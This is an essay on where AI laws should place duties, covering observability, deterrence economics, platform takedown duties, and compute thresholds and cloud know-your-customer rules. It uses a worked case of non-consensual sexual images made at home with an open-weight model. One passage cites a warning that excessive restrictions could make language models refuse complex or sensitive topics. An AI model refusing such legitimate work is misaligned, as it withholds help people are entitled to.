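# Placing AI regulatory obligations at the points where conduct is observable

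## What does it mean for conduct to be observable?

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) give people and companies duties, such as testing a model before release, reporting an accident, taking down an image, or not making certain images. In the United States, state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for legislators (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Such a law must specify a duty-holder, the person or company that must act or refrain from acting. The duty-holder need not be the one who causes the harm. For example, banks must check who their customers are, even though it is the customers who launder money.

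One proposal for deciding who should have regulatory duties is to place them at the stages of AI development and use where someone can notice and prove a breach, and not on private acts that nobody can detect. Its supporters expect such duties to produce better results, and expect bans on undetectable acts to weaken respect for law. Testing either idea requires identifying who does what with AI and defining "observable" more strictly than in everyday use.

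### From the chip to the private computer

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training sets. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. The processing power used is called compute, and engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model (inference) or adapt it by training it a little further on new examples (fine-tuning), usually with far less compute than the original training took.

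With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. Every request passes through those machines, so the developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it turns out to be hazardous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and which nobody can monitor centrally. Users can run such a model on their own computers with no provider involved, which is called local inference.

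A model can be both open-weight and hosted. A company can download open weights and sell access to the model, and that company then sees its customers' requests. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a tool, which the user runs and configures directly, from a service, which a third party manages. That distinction matters more for visibility than whether the weights are public.

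Curl and Rozenshtein divide the AI ecosystem into seven groups of actors: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms (such as marketplaces and social networks) and end users. They sort by function because one company can perform several functions. Google rents out computing, supplies data, develops models and deploys them. But a single company's acts can differ greatly in how observable they are, so the table is organized by act. For example, when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can see it, but the developer may test the same model without anyone outside the firm seeing.

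| Act | Who does it | Group in Curl and Rozenshtein's map | Who else could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling AI chips or renting them out | Chip firms, cloud companies | Chip designers and manufacturers; cloud companies | Customs officers, business customers |
| Training a large model | Developers, using suppliers' data | Data suppliers; model developers | Cloud companies, electricity suppliers, analysts of satellite pictures |
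| Publishing weights | Developers, including amateurs who adapt models | Model developers | Anyone online |
| Hosting weights for download | Model repositories such as Hugging Face | No group of their own; nearest to enabling platforms | Visitors to the site |
| Running a model for customers | Companies that offer AI products | Application deployers | Customers, who see their own results |
| Carrying output to other people | Social networks, marketplaces | Enabling platforms | Recipients, the person an image depicts |
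| Using a model on one's own computer | Individuals | End users | Usually nobody |

### Four questions about an act

For this proposal, conduct is observable if a regulator, or someone who must report to one, can detect and prove it at an acceptable cost. Whether an act meets this definition depends on who can see it, when, at what cost, and with what proof.

Who observes the conduct matters. Cloud companies measure their customers' use closely because they bill for it, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, but a regulator learns of a suspicious customer only if the company volunteers the information or the law requires it. Timing also matters, because some acts are irreversible. An official who sees a chip shipment at the border can still stop it, but one who learns of published model weights a week later may find that copies have already spread widely.

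The burden of observing conduct varies with the duty. Curl and Rozenshtein consider it fairly easy to verify whether a developer submitted a model for review before release, and harder to verify whether a company's internal safety practices match its public promises. For harder duties, regulators depend on whistleblowers, audits and investigations, which take more resources and give a less complete picture. The burden also includes the effect of surveillance on people who have done nothing wrong, as when a government searches everybody's computer, which could in principle detect a good deal of private misuse.

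Somebody may see an act clearly and still be unable to prove that it was unlawful. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 prohibits image generators made with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and has a parallel offence for intimate images of adults. If police find an image generator on a seized computer, with no prompts or pictures beside it, they can show what it is capable of producing, but that does not establish what its maker intended. Mai and colleagues report that there are no earlier prosecutions to draw on.

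Observability differs from traceability and controllability. An act is traceable if someone can reconstruct it afterwards from what it left behind, which may be possible even if it was private and nobody saw it. An act is controllable if someone can stop it. *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter on where to intervene in AI development, lists measurability and controllability as separate criteria, and an act can meet one without the other. Publishing a model's weights is highly visible, but nobody can recall the copies. Conversely, the chapter describes proposals for chips with built-in limits that would block unauthorised training runs, and such limits could work without any official watching the run. Cloud computing offers both observability and controllability, since the company can see heavy use and cut off the account immediately.

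### Visibility can change

The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote in *Code v2* (2006) that "what you can't know determines what you can control." His example is a state that wants to keep children away from pornography. To do so, the state has to know whether a user is a child, where the user is, and what the user is looking at. The internet of the mid-1990s provided none of this information.

Lessig called regulability "comparative, not absolute", and he did not think the internet had to stay as it was. The post office of his childhood accepted letters with no return address, but it could have demanded identification at the counter. Requiring cars to carry number plates made hit-and-run drivers easier to find. In 1995 Bavaria threatened executives of CompuServe, an online service, over pornography available to its customers there. CompuServe objected at first that it could only remove the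 material for the entire world. It then built a country-by-country filter, which meant it had to start working out who its users were and where they lived. Pressure on one visible company thus made its users visible in a way they had not been before. The claim that home use of AI is permanently undetectable is therefore a prediction about technology and politics as well as a description of the present.

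Conduct can also become harder to observe. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models on consumer hardware, without the monitoring that cloud services allow. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes users towards informal channels and foreign providers, which is known as displacement. Part of the evidence is a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey is decent evidence that people get round an employer's ban, but weaker evidence that they move from monitored services to private machines, the shift that matters most here, because it covered public tools, many of which are hosted.

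### One image, from download to posting

Take two adult students at the same university. One downloads an open-weight image model, adapts it with photographs of the other, makes sexual images of the classmate at home without consent, and posts one on a social network. (If the classmate were under eighteen, the images would be child sexual abuse material, and creating them would be a crime in England and Wales and under US federal law even if nobody ever posted them.)

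When someone downloads a model, the repository records the download and perhaps an account name. Some developers first ask for contact details and agreement to a use policy. Mai and colleagues observe that such steps can record who obtained a model but cannot enforce anything afterwards. The record is also nearly useless for picking out this student, because an illustrator's download looks the same and popular models have so many downloads. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face.

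Next the student collects photographs. If they come from the classmate's social media page, the company running the network sees one acquaintance looking at another's pictures, which is an ordinary use of the page.

The student adapts the model on their own computer, producing a small add-on file that steers it towards one person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found that this can take as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade machine. Training a frontier model can draw hundreds of megawatts, but this job would not stand out on a household electricity bill. If the student had rented a cloud machine, the cloud company would have account, payment and usage records, but even then a short job would resemble thousands of others.

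A repository's staff would learn much more if the student uploaded the add-on. Hawkins and colleagues counted almost 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads. Uploaders usually named the file after the person, so staff could have found many of these variants by reading the file names. The count excludes variants that their makers kept private.

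The student then makes the images on the home computer, where no company receives the request and nobody else is likely to notice. A hosted service would have received the request and could have refused it. The act does leave traces: the pictures, the add-on and the source photographs. The pictures may also carry a watermark, a faint signal identifying the model that produced them, although Mai and colleagues find the research mixed on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning.

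At this point the law differs between countries. In England and Wales the student has already committed an offence, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers the creation of intimate images without consent. In the US, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 criminalises distributing such images but leaves creation and possession to the states, some of which have acted. Police in either country would know equally little about what had happened in the room.

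Once the image is posted, the network has the image, an account, a time and probably an internet address, and other people can see the picture. But the network may not be able to tell by itself that the image is unlawful. Platforms catch known abusive images by comparing digital fingerprints, and a new image has no match. The picture also doesn't show whether the person in it is real or consented. The classmate can tell the network both. In the United States, the network has 48 hours to act after it receives a valid removal request from the classmate.

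The complaint also lets police work backwards from the account to the student and, with legal authority, to the student's computer. Mai and colleagues say that a watermarked image found there, together with other clues, can help distinguish someone who created a picture from someone who only downloaded it. But anonymous accounts, foreign servers and encryption can each make it expensive or impossible to identify a user, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. And if the student had sent the image through an encrypted chat, only the recipients could have reported it.

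So a prohibition on private creation can support a further charge once the posting comes to light, even if nobody saw the student create the images. If the student posts nothing and tells no one, discovery depends on luck, such as a seizure of the computer for some other reason. Nobody knows how often people make such images and keep them to themselves. Hawkins and colleagues could count downloads of models, but they concluded that figures for the images are unlikely to become available because use of the models is local and scattered.

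### The two claims

The effectiveness claim is that a duty on an observable act reduces more harm, for the same effort and intrusion, than one on an act nobody can detect. In the student's case, this favours obligations on the social network, and perhaps on the repository, over prohibiting what the student does at home. The legitimacy claim is that prohibitions on undetectable private acts weaken people's belief that the law deserves to be obeyed, whether or not they fear punishment.

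Curl and Rozenshtein come close to both when they write that a measure nobody can meaningfully enforce "may be worse than no intervention at all". They argue, without data, that it can create an illusion of oversight and can burden those who comply while bad actors ignore it. Neither reason shows that people lose respect for law, although an unfair burden is one way that might happen.

The claims about effectiveness and legitimacy could each be true without the other. Suppose duties on platforms remove far more abusive images than a law against creating them could. People might still respect that law, even if it is unenforced, because they think the conduct is wrong and would not engage in it anyway. Curl and Rozenshtein themselves say that penalties on users have expressive value because they mark which uses of AI violate shared norms. In this case, the effectiveness claim would be true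 and the legitimacy claim false. Now suppose people come to despise a prohibition they see others break with impunity, but platform duties achieve little because abusers move to sites abroad. Repealing the prohibition would then increase respect for the law without helping the people in the images.

The claims about effectiveness and legitimacy also require different evidence. To test effectiveness, researchers would compare how much harm occurs under different placements of duties. They would test legitimacy by finding out what people believe about the law, and whether an unenforced rule changed that belief or merely coincided with it.

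The difference matters a great deal to a legislature. England and Wales have both the creation offence and platform duties. If only the effectiveness claim is true, that combination can make sense, because the platform duties address most of the conduct and the offence covers the cases that come to light. If the legitimacy claim is also true, the offence does harm even in years when nobody is prosecuted under it, and the occasional extra conviction has to justify that harm.

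## Why should visibility decide who carries a legal duty?

The case for the effectiveness claim comes mostly from economics, and economists developed it with burglars, speeding drivers and tax evaders in mind. It starts with Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay first published in 1968, which treats breaking the law as a choice like any other. People break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of the same time and money, and the chance of punishment is one of the things they weigh.

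### What a rare penalty is worth

Someone indifferent to risk will be deterred only if they gain less from an offence than its expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose the law fines people $10,000 for making sexual images of a real person without consent, and police discover one case in 10,000. The expected penalty is $1, so the fine would deter a student only if the images were worth less than $1 to them. If police discovered half of all cases, the expected penalty would be $5,000. To reach $5,000 at the lower detection rate, the legislature would have to raise the fine to $50 million.

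This arithmetic does not yet favour putting duties on visible conduct. If only the product matters, a government can let detection fall close to zero, save the money it would have spent on police, and make up the difference with enormous fines. Becker took the possibility seriously. He wrote the total loss to society from an offence as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

Here O is the number of offences, p the probability of conviction and f the punishment. D is the net damage the offences do, and C is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishment, where b is the cost to society per unit of the offender's loss. For fines, b is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays. For prison it is above one, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. If offenders respond only to p times f, then halving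 p and doubling f leaves the number of offences unchanged and reduces C. The cheapest policy is therefore a ruinous fine with a tiny chance of being imposed. Becker saw a tendency of this kind in the English-speaking countries of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which convicted few offenders and punished them severely.

He also saw why it might fail. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks monstrous, so raising f can make convictions harder to get. Society may also dislike a lottery that ruins one offender and costs the other 9,999 nothing. Private users of AI, such as students, could not pay a $50 million fine. Once a fine exceeds everything an offender owns, the state can only increase the punishment with prison, and then b is no longer zero. Large companies can pay much larger fines, which is a reason to expect penalties to work better on them than on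 a hobbyist who runs a small download site.

A higher conviction rate costs more to achieve when offences are hard to solve. Victims can often identify an armed robber, for example, but seldom a burglar. When raising the conviction rate becomes more expensive, the best policy in Becker's model is to catch a smaller share of offenders, punish them somewhat more, and accept more offences. (If each additional offence also becomes more expensive to deal with, the number of offences can rise or fall.) A legislature that relied on punishing the student at home might therefore have to tolerate much of what it had prohibited.

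Later evidence further weakens the case for the enormous fine. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on deterrence in 2013, and *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". The summary adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly if people see only a slim chance of being caught. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, Nagin narrowed the finding to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of whatever follows. So a $50 million fine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being caught probably deters much less than a $10,000 fine with a 1 in 2 chance, although the two have the same expected value.

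This research mostly concerns ordinary crime and police work, and nobody has repeated it for people who generate images at home. It also concerns people's perceived chance of being caught. A student who hears of an arrest at a nearby university may overestimate the risk for a while, so a prohibition could deter more than its true detection rate would suggest.

### Watching the speed or watching the crash

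When a harmful act is hard to detect, the law can penalise a different act. The economist Donald Wittman analysed this choice in a 1977 article on monitoring inputs and outputs. A state that wants fewer road injuries can fine drivers for speeding (the input), whether or not they hit anyone, or make them pay for the crashes they cause (the output). The better choice depends heavily on what each costs to monitor. Crashes are rarer than speeding and easier to detect, which favours penalising crashes. That approach works badly when nobody can tell who caused the harm, when the person who did could never pay for it, or when the harm is too great to accept even once.

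AI presents both situations. The student's posted picture is an output, and the classmate has a strong reason to report it. The download that made the picture possible is an input, and it looks the same as an illustrator's download, so monitoring the output is clearly easier. With a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, few legislatures would want to wait for the output, so some laws use the amount of compute used in training as a rough proxy for danger. The principle of regulating what is observable therefore doesn't by itself determine whether to regulate early or late.

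Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued in 2001 that governments often use crude limits and bans, where economics textbooks recommend a tax on the harm, because violations of a crude rule are easier to detect. If Sunday trading is banned, anybody walking past can see that a shop is open when it should be closed. To enforce a special tax on Sunday sales, an inspector would need the shop's accounts and would need to trust them. The ban is worse in theory, since it also stops sales that do no harm, but it may be better once the cost of enforcement is counted.

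Neither article requires the duty to fall on anyone other than the person doing the harm. The idea of placing it on someone else comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, whose 1986 article on gatekeepers examined third parties who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who will not certify false accounts. Kraakman thought a gatekeeper duty made sense under four conditions. Ordinary penalties must fail to deter wrongdoers. The gatekeeper must lack sufficient reasons of its own to step in. It must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoers want or what alternatives the market offers them. And legal rules must be able to induce it to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

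In the student's case the first condition clearly holds. The second holds only to a degree, because a social network has some commercial interest in not hosting abuse. AI causes the most trouble for the third. A company that runs a hosted image model can refuse the student's request, but the student can then make the picture with an open-weight model on a home computer. The network that receives the picture is in a better position, as long as the student wants to reach that network's audience. Copyright owners have pressed internet companies to act as gatekeepers for decades, with mixed results that depend largely on this third condition. The fourth depends on the classmate, whose complaint gives the network information it could hardly have found alone.

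A duty can be easy to enforce and still prevent little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 students make such images and 200 of them post one. A ban on making images that deters 2% of the 1,000 prevents 20 cases completely. A removal duty that works nine times in ten cuts short 180 cases, but only after some people have seen the pictures, and it does nothing about the 800 students who kept theirs private. Whether cutting short 180 cases is better than preventing 20 depends on how fast pictures spread and how much harm an image kept private does, and the probability of detection doesn't tell us either.

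### Income that somebody else reports

Taxation is the best test of whether visibility changes behaviour, because the same tax applies to income that the authorities can see and income that they cannot. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, ran a field experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of over 40,000 income-tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined the returns of a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. The following year, randomly chosen filers in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

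The audits found that evasion was well under 1% for income that an employer, a bank or another third party had also reported, and around 40% for income that only the filer reported. Many taxpayers were thus willing to cheat, but Danes looked honest overall mainly because third parties report most Danish income, which left most taxpayers unable to cheat on it. The letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

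The pattern is similar in the United States. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sorts income by what it calls "visibility", meaning how far third parties report it or deduct tax from it. People misreport 55% of income that is subject to little or no such reporting, such as the profits of many small businesses. They misreport 6% of income that is subject to substantial reporting, and 1% where the employer also deducts the tax before paying the worker.

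The drop from 55% to 6% is more relevant to the effectiveness claim, because withholding does more than make income visible. It also largely removes the worker's choice about whether to pay. In AI, withholding would correspond to a hosted service refusing a request, and reporting would correspond to the service keeping a record.

Some of the gap between these percentages may have nothing to do with reporting, because wage earners and small business owners are different people with different habits. The randomly sent letters in Denmark help address this problem, because they changed behaviour only where no third party was reporting. The 55% is also partly an estimate, since auditors miss some hidden income and the IRS uses a statistical correction to account for it.

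An estimated $696 billion of US tax for 2022 was not paid voluntarily and on time, according to Johnson in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. Understated income and other errors on timely returns account for $539 billion of that. After late payments and enforcement, $606 billion would remain unpaid, and EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported in November 2026 that no newer official figure existed. But the 2022 figures provide no new evidence on visibility. The IRS mostly assumed that people complied as they had in earlier audits, according to its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), and for individual income tax those audits covered returns from about 2014 to 2016.

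The tax evidence supports third-party duties in AI most strongly where the third party's ordinary records come close to proving a violation, and much less where they show only that something happened. An employer's wage report contains almost exactly the number the tax office needs. The payroll department produces it anyway, and an official can compare it with the worker's return by machine. Few AI records are this close to what a regulator needs. A cloud company's record of a short fine-tuning job does not show whether the job was innocent. A network's copy of a picture comes closer to proof once the person in it has said that they did not consent.

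### When the visible thing is the wrong thing

Regulators who choose duties because compliance is easy to observe may police what they can measure while the harm continues elsewhere. In the standard analysis, published in 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may neglect the pupils' curiosity and clear speaking, which the tests miss. When the tasks compete for the teacher's time, strongly rewarding the measured one can do more damage than not rewarding it at all.

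Because an AI developer's safety staff have limited time, a law that penalises missing test reports gives the company reason to produce reports and spend less time on careful testing if regulators cannot tell a careful test from a careless one. Similarly, a social network that is penalised for missing a removal deadline, but not for deleting lawful pictures, has reason to delete any picture it is unsure about.

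Much depends on whether the visible task competes with the invisible one. A developer that has to run a demanding test may learn things that make its other safety work easier. Legislators can also choose visible acts that lie close to the harm. Removing an abusive image reduces harm directly, while filing a document is at best a step towards reducing it. The objection therefore seems to me much more damaging to duties such as paperwork copied from other industries than to removal duties.

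Another objection comes from accident law. Since Guido Calabresi's work around 1970, many legal economists have held that liability should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. That party may not be the most visible one. The student could prevent all the harm at no cost by not making the images, while the network has to pay staff to answer complaints.

The reply is that the cost of enforcement counts too. Suppose that avoiding the harm costs a user $1 and a platform $20 per case, but that enforcing the duty costs $100 per case against users and $5 against the platform. If both duties work equally well, society pays $101 per case when the duty falls on users and $25 when it falls on the platform. This reply is strong for home users, whom the state could watch only at great expense. It is weaker for a company whose conduct is hidden now but could be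 made visible. If a developer can cheaply remove abusive pictures from its training data, but outsiders cannot see whether it did, a legislature might do better to require records of the data than to move the duty to a more visible company that would find the harm harder to prevent.

Rules that apply early in the chain also tend to be blunt, which Curl and Rozenshtein treat as a general feature of upstream interventions. A chip seller does not know what a customer will eventually do with the chips, and a developer who removes a capability removes it for illustrators as well as abusers. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that restricting a model's offensive capabilities may degrade its beneficial ones, and they warn that excessive restrictions could make language models refuse complex or sensitive topics, making them less useful for education and research.

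A blunt rule does less harm when the duty it imposes is light. A know-your-customer duty requires a company to verify and record who its customers are, which leaves an honest customer with some paperwork and less privacy. A duty to refuse service can deny that customer the service altogether. The argument for requiring only records is stronger the earlier a stage is in the chain and the less anyone there can know about harm.

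### What the other companies do

Companies in a supply chain respond to one another's obligations. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies, one that makes a general-purpose AI model and one that adapts it for a particular use. The model maker chooses how much safety to build in, the application company then adds more, and the two share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

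The simplest version of the model covers only safety. In an example with invented numbers, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, so each receives 2. Adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

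Now suppose the law requires the application company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 1.8. The model maker can add no safety itself, knowing that the application company will have to do the work. The application company still makes a small profit, so it complies.

| Rule | Safety added by model maker | Safety added by application company | Final safety | Model maker's profit | Application company's profit |
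|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Application company must reach 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Model maker must reach 1.2, application company 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The regulated company works harder, but the product is less safe than before. In the last row, both companies carry a duty, safety rises, and both earn more than they did with no rule because each can count on the other's contribution. In this example, a minimum slightly above 2 for the application company alone would also have raised safety. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer explains that a "weak" rule in their sense requires no more than the level the companies would have reached anyway. He compares it to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while suppliers have no duties and relax their own checks.

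Laufer and colleagues find that the backfiring effect persists across a wide range of settings, including some where the companies bargain over their shares. The result comes from a theoretical model and does not measure any existing law. It also depends on the assumption that safer products earn more, which may not hold for every kind of harm. Still, it points to a real danger for the effectiveness claim, because a legislature guided only by visibility might put the whole duty on application companies, whose products outsiders can test, and none on the developer, whose internal work is harder to check.

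Putting a duty on both companies solves the problem in the model, where the regulator can tell whether each has met its minimum. In practice, the developer's minimum must be something that someone can verify, such as a test that outsiders can repeat. Otherwise, the regulator can enforce only the other company's duty.

### Random inspection

A regulator can deter conduct without observing all of it. The Danish audits and letters, for example, raised self-reported income, which nobody else was monitoring. If random audits work on hidden income, they might also work on hidden uses of AI, and visibility would then matter less than the effectiveness claim implies.

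The Danish letters, however, told people that their chance of an audit was either 100% or 50%. They show that a high and well-publicised chance of inspection deters hidden conduct, but not that a chance of one in a thousand would. Tax offices also have a list of taxpayers, a return from nearly every one of them, and the power to demand supporting papers, all of which police lack in this field.

For private image-making, the equivalent of an audit is a search of someone's computer. In a country of 20 million homes, searching one in a thousand each year would mean 20,000 searches, nearly all of them in homes where no one had done anything wrong. Even if every search of a guilty household found the evidence, a $10,000 fine would give such a household an expected penalty of $10 a year. Raising that to the $5,000 in the earlier example would require searching half the country's homes each year.

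Companies are a more promising target for random audits. A developer's internal tests and a hosted service's handling of abuse reports are mostly invisible from outside, but the companies are few and known. The law can require them to keep records and show them to an inspector. A legislature could have a third of them inspected every year without sending inspectors into anyone's home. An inspector would still have to judge whether the records were complete, which is harder than checking a wage report against a tax return.

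## What can be seen in chips, data centres and cloud accounts?

A regulator can audit only the companies it knows about. The developers of the largest AI models are easy to detect, because training one takes thousands of chips, an industrial building and as much electricity as a town. Sastry, Heim and colleagues start from this fact in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the source of the standard argument for regulating AI through compute.

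They say compute has three properties besides being detectable. First, it is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, and a chip that is busy with one customer's calculation can't do another's. A published dataset or algorithm, by contrast, costs almost nothing to copy. Second, compute is quantifiable, because an official can count chips and multiply by their rated speed. Third, few companies make it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Curl and Rozenshtein put the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of advanced chip production at about 90%, and Nvidia's share of AI chip design at 80–95%. Chip production is therefore a chokepoint, a stage that most of an activity must pass through and that few actors control.

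Sastry and colleagues rate compute against the other things that go into a model, and against the finished model:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

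These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The first row contains the main argument, which is that training a leading model is easy to notice but the finished model is easy to hide. One copy may need only a few dozen chips to run, and anyone who steals or downloads the model can put copies anywhere. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment alone would miss some of the most dangerous uses, and that a government should also watch development, when the operation is still large enough to see.

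### What each signal reveals

A chip seller knows how many chips it sold, of what type, and to whom. Its sales records can become outdated as soon as the sale is made, because the buyer can resell the chips, rent them out or smuggle them abroad.

Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that AI developers have used widely. A standard unit of eight draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs about 25 megawatts before cooling, or roughly what 20,000 American homes use. An operator has to plan a load that large with the electricity company before connecting it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres in the world exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023, few enough for officials to visit them all.

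Data centres can cover several football fields, and satellite pictures show the buildings and their cooling equipment. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. The greater difficulty is that satellite pictures and electricity meters don't show which models run inside, and most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

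Cloud billing records show how much computing a customer used and when, but they exist only where the developer rents its computing. Google trains models on its own machines, so no independent company has a bill to show the regulator. Outsiders can see Google's data centres, but they depend on Google for records of how the machines were used.

### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate the compute used in training with a simple formula:

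C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) the developer trains the model on. The 6 is approximate. For each token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust the weights.

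Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by 6 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. That is nearly four times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and well under half the threshold in California's SB 53.

| Rule | Training compute above which it applies | What it requires | Status |
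|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations, including adversarial tests | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information, incident reports, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training and security | Revoked January 2025 |

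The tenfold gap between the EU and Californian thresholds matters in practice. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the compute used to train several well-known models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The research group Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, both above the European threshold and below the Californian one. If that last estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, would not by itself have brought the company under SB 53.

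A compute threshold does have one advantage over a test of what a model can do, which can't be run until the model exists. The developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D) before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply.

### What a cloud company can learn without reading the data

A know-your-customer duty on a cloud company might include telling the government about large customers. The company could identify them from its billing records of chip-hours and energy, without opening their files. It can also often guess whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Training tends to keep thousands of linked chips busy day and night for weeks, while demand from people using a finished model rises and falls with the time of day.

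Suppose a cloud customer had trained Llama 3.1-405B on rented machines. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, which is typical, the job would take about 67 days. The cloud company would know the number of chips and days, but not the number of parameters or tokens. Running at full speed for that long, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold. However, an H100 works about twice as fast on less precise numbers, which would raise the maximum to 1.9 × 10^26. The company therefore could not tell from the bill alone whether its customer had crossed the Californian threshold. It could be fairly confident that the customer had crossed the European one, since staying below it would have meant leaving about nine-tenths of the chips' capacity unused.

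The records would not show what data the customer used, what the model can do or what the customer wants it for. If a customer divided the work among several cloud companies, each company would also see only part of it, unless the companies reported to a common register.

A duty to report more than this carries risks. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that detailed tracking could expose trade secrets such as training techniques, and that officials with the power to cut off computing might use that power against companies the governing party dislikes. Because a cloud company can cut off an account quickly, a mistaken or politically motivated order also does more damage.

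### Know-your-customer rules so far

The United States has been trying to create a general duty of this kind since January 2021, when an order from the first Trump administration called for one. President Biden's 2023 order added reporting on AI. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed detailed rules, which Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024) summarises. American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the technical definition of these models for later. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted.

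Export law has moved further, though for years it covered selling chips but not renting them out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore use the same chip in a data centre abroad.

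The Bureau has since closed much of this gap. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made possible some chip exports to China that the Bureau had previously refused. As one condition, the Federal Register text requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes similar conditions in deals with particular countries.

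A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers and those customers' indirect owners. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence to keep serving them.

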